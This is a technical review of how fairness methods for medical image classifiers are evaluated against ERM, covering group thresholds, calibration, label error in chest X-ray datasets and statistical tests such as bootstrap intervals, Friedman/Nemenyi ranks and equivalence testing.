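Moving the threshold doesn't solve every problem. In CXRMultisite, fewer than 2% of patients have pneumonia, and most of them come from one hospital, while most healthy patients come from another. In the detailed results, ERM classified every patient as healthy, although its AUC was 93.1%. GroupDRO, used here to balance only the diagnoses, raised balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 90.4%, with an AUC of 92.8%. Yet worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for both, because balancing the diagnoses corrected the threshold but the model still relied on the hospital.

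The summary table for this dataset gives different worst-group accuracies, 50.1% for ERM and 59.2% for GroupDRO. The apparent gains on CXRMultisite should therefore count as weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

### What higher worst-group accuracy can cost

Resampling raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert by more than 30 points but lowered overall accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%, which is about 3,000 additional errors among 33,419 test images. By the estimate above, the number of abnormal X-rays classified as normal rose from about 2,000 to 6,100. Only 29% of the X-rays that the resampled model classified as normal were labelled normal, compared with 42% for ERM.

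These errors would be serious if a hospital used the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist could skip. With balanced training and a cut-off of 0.5, the model would clear an X-ray that had a 90% chance of being abnormal. The same cut-off could suit screening for a rare and dangerous disease, where the positive label means illness. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging every patient with at least a 10% risk minimises the expected harm. The threshold should depend on the relative harm of the two errors, but balancing the diagnoses sets it regardless of that harm.

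Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lower of the precisions for the two diagnoses. They describe this as a fundamental trade-off. Part of it comes from the cut-off, because lowering it finds more true cases but usually admits a larger share of false ones. A model that ranks patients better could improve both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that every gain in worst-group accuracy must reduce precision.

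Higher worst-group accuracy also tended to come with worse calibration. On CheXpert, resampling raised the calibration error from 5.0% to 20.1%. Much of this increase should be reversible, because dividing the predicted odds by nine undoes the effect of the weights without changing the ranking. But DFR also had a calibration error of 20.0% on MIMIC-CXR, where the diagnoses were much closer to balanced, so the weights cannot be the only cause.

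Calibration affects fairness because the same score cut-off can correspond to different risks in different groups. Suppose a hospital treats patients who score at least 0.3. If that score corresponds to a true risk of 30% in group A and 20% in group B, patients in B are treated at a lower risk than those in A. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods for equalised odds can create such differences, so decisions may no longer match the thresholds in clinical guidelines. They lean towards using the model with the most accurate risk estimates and applying the same risk threshold to everyone. They expect ERM or Balanced ERM to produce that model.

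If a clinic has not yet chosen a threshold, comparing methods' sensitivity at the same specificity is fairer than comparing their decisions at a score of 0.5, because a method can't gain sensitivity by accepting more false positives. This comparison describes only one operating point, so it works best alongside AUC and calibration in each group.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A shared threshold can work poorly for a small group even when it works well overall. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies this problem in conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the true label, and it should match a stated rate, such as 90%.

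The method scores each label by how poorly it fits the image. Using calibration images with known labels, it finds the threshold below which 90% of the true labels' scores fall. For a new image, it keeps every label that scores no higher than the threshold. "Calibration" here means setting this threshold, not matching predicted risks to observed frequencies.

An ERM classifier using CLIP features covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration images, so it had almost no influence on the shared threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the same model's worst-group coverage to 85%.

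The choice of training method mattered much less with separate thresholds than with a shared one. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, worst-group coverage varied between training methods by up to 35.8 percentage points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 with separate ones. Octadion and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained an entire ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the spread between three versions fell from 24.9 points to 0.4.

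The title overstates the advantage over training in at least one respect. In the CLIP example, the best robust training method, DFR, reached 85.0% worst-group coverage with a shared threshold, about the same as ERM with separate thresholds. Changing the thresholds was simpler because it needed no retraining. Separate thresholds also guarantee coverage close to the target by design, apart from sampling error.

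The better coverage came from larger sets. In the CLIP example, the average number of labels per set in the worst-served group rose from 1.08 to 1.28. Since there are only two possible labels, at least 28% of that group's sets must have contained both, and a set with both labels gives no information about the species. In a clinic, a doctor would have to make the decision in such cases. Benchmarks therefore need to report the average set size in each group alongside worst-group coverage.

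The experiments used photographs of birds and celebrities, with groups defined by label and attribute together, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to patient groups. Separate thresholds also require knowing the attribute for each new image. When Octadion and colleagues predicted it from the image instead, worst-group coverage stayed within two points in 30 of 34 comparisons using their main scoring rule. They advise against inferring a protected attribute where doing so would affect decisions about individuals, which would exclude most clinical uses.

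The study supports adding ERM with group-specific thresholds as a baseline in fairness benchmarks when the clinic can lawfully use recorded group labels. Without this baseline, researchers may credit a new training method for an improvement that changing the thresholds could provide.

### When parity is the better aim

Zong and colleagues match parity to scarce resources and max-min fairness to diagnosis, a distinction that depends on what happens after the model makes a prediction. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would benefit equally from intensive care, but only 100 beds are available. If need is easier to detect in group A, using the model's predictions might result in 70 beds for A and 30 for B. Moving 20 beds to B achieves parity without reducing the number of patients who benefit. This differs from levelling down because the beds group A loses go to patients in group B who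 need them.

Max-min fairness leads to the same division in this example, because any split other than 50 beds each leaves one group with fewer. The two aims usually agree when every gain for one group is a loss for the other. They differ when one group can improve without making the other worse off, or when no available change would bring the worse-off group up to the other's level.

AUC is a poor way to check parity when scores are used to allocate beds. Two groups can have the same AUC and receive very different shares of the beds, because allocation depends on how one group's scores compare with the other's. The relevant measure is the share of patients in need in each group who receive a bed. Zong and colleagues use the AUC gap as their main indicator of parity, so their results provide little evidence about fairness in the allocation decisions for which they recommend it.

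Zhang and colleagues note that max-min fairness avoids conflicts between definitions of parity, such as the one between calibration and equalised odds. It still requires a choice of error measure, and that choice can change which group is worst served.

They also argue that some gaps need no correction, such as those that arise because diagnosis is harder in older patients with several conditions. This is a good objection to equalising scores automatically, but it needs evidence that the difficulty comes from the disease. Late referrals, poor images and wrong labels can also make a group look harder to diagnose.

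Sharply separating diagnosis from allocation understates the case for parity in diagnosis, because a positive result often leads to a limited resource, such as a specialist appointment. If equal numbers of men and women have a cancer, and a model detects 90% of cases in men and 75% in women, men will make up about 55% of the correctly referred patients. When appointments are scarce, the model's lower sensitivity in women gives them less access to treatment.

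A performance gap between groups can also reveal a problem that max-min fairness misses. Raising one group's AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 improves worst-group performance, but if another group has an AUC of 0.95, the developer still needs to find out why the two differ. For most diagnostic models, it makes sense to choose between candidates by worst-group performance and treat a large remaining gap as a reason to investigate. When a model's output directly determines how a fixed resource is divided, parity in access should also be a criterion for choosing the model.

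### When the test labels are wrong

Investigating a performance gap should include checking the labels. Zhang and colleagues selected 1,200 reports from MIMIC-CXR that the labelling software had classified as "No Finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. A radiologist read each report without seeing the X-ray and confirmed only 64.1% of the labels. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, and the gap in model performance ran in the same direction.

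The audit covered only reports the software had labelled normal, so it cannot show how many normal X-rays the software labelled abnormal. One radiologist judged all the reports. Patients with several conditions may have been harder for both the software and the radiologist to classify. The sample gave extra weight to smaller ethnic groups, so the 64.1% figure may not hold for the whole dataset.

If it did hold, the labels would seriously distort the AUC. Let $v$ be the share of "No Finding" labels that are correct, and suppose every X-ray labelled abnormal really is abnormal. A model that sorted X-rays perfectly into normal and abnormal would rank a fraction $v$ of the pairs correctly and give tied scores to the rest. Ties count as half, so its measured AUC would be

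$$v+\frac{1-v}{2}=\frac{1+v}{2}.$$

With $v=0.641$, the perfect classifier would have an AUC of 0.82. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ERM's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.854. ERM could get a higher AUC than a perfect classifier on these labels by learning which abnormalities the software tends to miss, such as mild ones, and scoring them as almost normal. Reproducing the software's mistakes would then raise ERM's AUC, and a method that diagnosed more accurately could appear worse.

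Label error rates that differ between groups can also create a performance gap. If 75% of the "No Finding" labels were correct for younger patients and 50% for older ones, a perfect classifier would have AUCs of 0.875 and 0.75, and the gap of 0.125 would come entirely from the labels. Training with GroupDRO could make matters worse, because label errors raise the older group's loss and the method then gives more weight to that group, whose labels are less reliable.

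Outcomes recorded elsewhere can offer a partial check on the labels. Zhang and colleagues linked 42,877 X-rays to hospital records and compared ERM's "No Finding" scores with deaths in hospital and lengths of stay. Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the original labels, but it differed considerably by age when measured against length of stay, so patients of different ages with the same score had different chances of a long stay. This could mean that the labels are biased, but hospitals may also have good reasons to keep older patients longer.

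Segmentation errors have a direction as well as a size. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes an audit for both that doesn't require clean outlines. The audit divides the images into several parts and predicts the labels for each part with a model trained on the others. It then finds the pixels where a confident prediction disagrees with the recorded label, and compares how often they occur in each group.

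Suppose the model confidently predicts a lesion of 1,000 pixels. One annotator's outline contains all of them plus 200 more, and another's leaves out 167 and adds none. Both outlines have a Dice score of 0.91 against the prediction. The audit subtracts the number of missing pixels from the number of extra ones and divides by the area covered by either the prediction or the outline. This gives +0.17 for the first outline and −0.17 for the second. An average that is clearly positive in one group and near zero in another would suggest that annotators draw outlines too large in the first group.

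The audit can't show whether the model or the annotator is wrong. If annotators consistently draw lesions too small on darker skin, a model trained on those outlines may learn to do the same, leaving little disagreement to detect. The audit is better suited to choosing which images to re-examine than to declaring a dataset unbiased.

The most direct way to check whether label errors affect the comparison is to have experts relabel part of the test set. They should see the images as well as the reports, because better software for reading reports cannot correct a radiologist's mistake. The sample should include normal and abnormal labels from every group, and the experts should not know what any model predicted. The experimenter can then score ERM and the debiasing method on both sets of labels. If their ranking changes, the original comparison mainly measured which model reproduced the recorded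 labels better.

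## Testing whether a difference from ERM is real

A debiasing method can score higher than ERM by chance, even when the labels are correct and both methods had the same tuning. Chance affects a comparison in three places, and each needs a different tool.

| Source of noise | What a repeat of the study would change | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The trained model | Repeated training runs |
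| Finite test set | The patients used for testing | Bootstrap interval on the paired difference |
| Choice of datasets | The diseases, hospitals and kinds of image | Rank test across datasets |

Many papers use none of these tools. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers ran a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set for classification had 500 images. They estimate that showing a lead of that size convincingly takes at least 4,000 images. A fairness comparison needs even more, because each group is only part of the test set.

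### Noise from the random seed

The seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of the training images. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times on census data. A measure of equalised odds varied widely between runs, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Most of the variation came from the order of the data. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable, and three debiasing methods did not remove the instability.

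The fairness score also jumped between consecutive passes through the data within a single run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest using this variation to estimate seed noise when retraining would take too much compute. The jumps also mean that a paper reporting only the final checkpoint gives only one score from a wide range.

Seed noise and test-set noise are separate. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned the same speech recognition model with six seeds. The error rate for the worst-served group spanned 4.68 percentage points across seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In another test, enlarging the test set almost fourfold made the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from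 1.27 to 1.22.

Seed noise is not always this large. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), it was small compared with the differences between methods on every dataset except one, whose test set had only 400 rows. Experimenters therefore need to measure it in their own comparisons.

In Tan and colleagues' skin-lesion results on HAM10000, Bias Mimicking scored 1.8 points higher than ERM in worst-group AUC over five runs each, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.0 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(1.5^2+2.0^2)/5}\approx 1.1$ points, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 4.5, which includes zero. MCDP scored 4.4 points lower than ERM, with an interval from about 1.6 to 7.1, so seed noise alone is unlikely to explain its deficit. With a single run of each method, a difference would need to be almost five points to be distinguishable from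 noise of this size.

### Noise from a finite test set

More runs cannot correct for an unusual set of test patients, because every run uses the same ones. Suppose a group has 30 diseased and 270 healthy test patients, and a model's AUC in that group is 0.80. Hanley and McNeil published a standard formula for the uncertainty in 1982:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}.$$

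Here $A$ is the AUC, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients. $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two randomly chosen diseased patients both score higher than one healthy patient. $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one diseased patient scores higher than two healthy ones. The standard error is 0.050, so the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90.

| Diseased patients | Healthy patients | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.80 |
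|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 2,700 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 120 | 1,080 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 480 | 4,320 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

The rarer label limits the precision of a group's AUC, so when few patients are diseased, having ten times as many healthy ones barely helps. Even large datasets can have too few patients with the rarer label. Zong and colleagues set aside a tenth of CheXpert for testing, which would contain only about 110 "No Finding" images of patients over 80. Their heart CT test set would have about 12 diseased patients under 60, and an AUC of 0.60 in that group would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.43 to 0.77.

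A comparison with ERM can be more precise than these intervals suggest, because both models score the same patients. A patient with an unusually faint tumour lowers both AUCs, so much of the error cancels in the difference. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference in the 30-patient group is 0.022. A lead of 0.02 would then have an interval from about −0.02 to 0.06. The experimenter would need about ten times as many patients, or 300 diseased and 2,700 healthy, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

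The bootstrap that Pfohl and colleagues applied to hospital records in 2021 gives this interval without a formula or an assumed correlation. With images, the experimenter should resample patients within the group, keep each patient's images together, and score both models on every resample.

Comparing two models' separate intervals by eye can miss a difference that a paired analysis would detect, because the intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Tests between groups can show that one model performs badly for a group, but not whether a second model performs better for it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), for example, compares each group's AUC with that of all other patients.

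Zhang and colleagues bootstrapped the difference from Balanced ERM by resampling both their five trained models and the test images. Their intervals therefore include some variation from training, though any two of the five models shared three quarters of their training data. With 250 resamplings, each end of an interval depends on only about six extreme draws. More resamplings would take little computation, since they require no further training.

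Even a correctly calculated bootstrap interval can be unreliable in a small group. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of test sets from distributions with known performance and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task. In classification, most failures involved imbalanced data, and no interval method fixed them. They warn that treating several images of one patient as independent generally makes intervals too narrow.

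Noise inflates the measured gap between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Suppose two groups both have a true AUC of 0.80 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The measured gap would average 0.056, even though the true gap is zero. With four such groups, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 0.10. Bootstrapping adds more noise, so a 95% interval can miss the true gap far more than 5% of the time. For a comparison with ERM, the paired difference within each named group is easier to interpret than the change in the gap.

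A full analysis combines the noise from the finite test set with the noise from random training seeds. If the paired difference has a test-set standard error of 0.022 and each method's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the 95% interval is ±0.070 with one run per method, ±0.050 with five and ±0.044 with fifty. After about five runs, adding test patients narrows the interval much more than adding training runs.

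### Rank tests across datasets

A clear advantage on one dataset still does not show that a method works for medical images in general. Zong and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both address this with a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test. The procedure uses only the order of the methods on each dataset:

1. On each dataset, rank the $k$ methods from 1 (best) to $k$. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
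2. Average each method's ranks over the $N$ datasets to get $R_j$ for method $j$.
3. Calculate the Friedman statistic, which measures how far the average ranks spread around their midpoint:

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

4. If the statistic is larger than chance would plausibly produce, compare pairs of methods with the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

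$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. At the 5% level, it is 3.22 for 11 methods and 3.31 for 13.

*MEDFAIR* compares 11 algorithms. Its detailed same-distribution results cover 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, because the smaller set of brain scans appears only in the shifted tests. For worst-group AUC, the published average ranks give a Friedman statistic of about 42, above the 5% threshold of 18.3, so the algorithms differ. For two algorithms to differ significantly, their average ranks must be at least 3.6 apart, or 3.4 if all 20 combinations counted. SWAD has an average rank of 2.79 and ERM 5.12, and this difference of 2.33 is too small to be significant.

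| Comparison | Methods | Combinations or datasets | Critical difference | ERM's average worst-group rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MEDFAIR*, same-distribution tests | 11 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| *MEDFAIR*, shifted tests | 11 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| NH-Fair | 13 | 7 | 6.9 | about 6 |

The best possible average rank is 1, so a method that came first on all seven NH-Fair datasets would be only about five ranks ahead of ERM, less than the 6.9 needed for a significant difference. The shifted tests in *MEDFAIR* have the same problem. In both comparisons, ERM ranked in the middle of the table or better, and a method could have beaten it significantly on worst-group performance only if ERM had ranked among the worst.

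The calculation also assumes that the combinations are independent, which they are not when several use the same images. *MEDFAIR* counts CheXpert three times, for age, sex and race. Neither ERM nor SWAD uses group labels in training, so the three comparisons of these methods differ mainly in tuning and model selection. SWAD's overall AUC was between 88.75% and 88.79% in all three.

Dependence of this kind can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) applies a Friedman test to 15 findings from a single collection of chest X-rays and reports a statistic of 133.1 for worst-group AUC. The maximum possible with six methods and 15 findings is 75, so the test seems to count each finding twice, once for age and once for sex. The p-value, about $5\times10^{-27}$, reflects how consistently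 the methods ranked on this one dataset and gives little information about how they would rank on another hospital's images.

### SWAD and the meaning of "not significant"

SWAD had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM in 14 of the 18 same-distribution combinations. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. But combinations that share a dataset may not be independent. When they are averaged within each dataset, SWAD is ahead on seven of nine datasets, and the corresponding probability is 18%, which is considerably weaker evidence of a difference.

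The size of the advantage is more informative than the count. SWAD's lead over ERM in worst-group AUC averages 1.7 points across the nine datasets, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.9. That range includes both no advantage and an advantage that many clinics would want. More than half of the average comes from HAM10000, where ERM did unusually badly and ranked last of the eleven algorithms when patients were grouped by sex. On the two chest X-ray collections, which have by far the most patients, SWAD ranked first in all six combinations, but five of its six leads over ERM were between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

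A result that is "not significantly better than ERM" is therefore weak evidence that a method is no better. Suppose a method truly beats ERM on three quarters of all medical datasets. A simple test that counts wins and losses would detect this only 52% of the time with 18 independent datasets, and 13% with seven. The Nemenyi test can be even stricter, because it also corrects for every comparison among the other methods.

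Someone choosing a method for a hospital might reply that an advantage too small to show up across ten datasets gives little reason to adopt it. That reply is convincing when the method requires group labels, several extra hyperparameters and a new validation process, because the hospital should expect a visible benefit from the extra work. ERM is also simpler to maintain, so it is reasonable to require evidence that another method is better before choosing it.

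The reply works less well for SWAD, which needs no group labels or separate training run, though it adds three settings to tune. Even an uncertain best estimate of 1.7 points could justify trying SWAD on the hospital's own images, since the developer only needs to know whether it helps there. The reply is also only about which method to adopt, so it does not support the stronger scientific claim that debiasing methods and ERM perform equally well.

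### Showing that a method is no better than ERM

To support that stronger claim, researchers have to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, before seeing the results. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions. In the usual version of the test, the two methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. If researchers only need to rule out a worthwhile gain from the debiasing method, only the upper end of the interval has to fall below the margin.

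If the equivalence margin is 0.02 in a group's AUC, an interval from −0.03 to 0.04 shows neither a significant difference, because it includes zero, nor equivalence, because it extends beyond the margin. An interval from 0.002 to 0.012 shows a real advantage that is too small to matter. The margin should reflect clinical consequences, such as the number of missed cancers a hospital would accept to avoid the extra work. Choosing it after seeing the results would allow almost any result to count as equivalence.

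Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a lot of data. In the earlier example with 30 diseased patients, the 90% interval for the paired difference extends 0.037 to either side, so it cannot fit inside a margin of 0.02. If the methods perform equally well, a study needs about 320 diseased patients in the group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a margin of 0.02, and about 1,300 with a margin of 0.01. Both figures ignore variation between training seeds. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), retraining one network with a new seed changed six of 60 fairness verdicts, and two of the six were verdicts of equivalence. Those data were tabular, but the finding is a good reason to repeat training before declaring two methods equivalent.

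Planning fewer comparisons makes both kinds of test more sensitive. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, but only ten include ERM. The next table gives the rank difference that the same-distribution tests in *MEDFAIR* would require under three comparison plans.

| Comparisons planned beforehand | Required difference in average rank |
|---|---|
| All 55 pairs | 3.6 |
| Ten methods, each against ERM | 3.1 |
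| SWAD against ERM only | 2.2 |

SWAD's difference of 2.33 would pass only under the last plan. Nobody can apply that plan to the existing results, because those results are the reason for singling out SWAD. Researchers running a new benchmark could choose SWAD in advance and test it on datasets that *MEDFAIR* did not use.

More datasets also help, provided they are independent. If the rank difference stayed at 2.33, about 42 independent combinations would be needed for it to be significant in the full Nemenyi test. Adding another attribute to CheXpert would raise the count without adding a new hospital or disease. Researchers could also report the average difference in AUC with its interval, as in the SWAD calculation above, because ranks don't show how large a difference is.

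Some groups will remain too small for either kind of test. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, has a median of 308 test patients per group and a minimum of 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's outcomes must be to reach significance at each group size. With only a handful of patients, even the most extreme outcome may not reach it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a result unresolved and reporting the group's size, its interval and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Researchers can then collect more data or pool related groups. If they suspect harm, they can also examine which features the model uses and how the clinic acts on its output.
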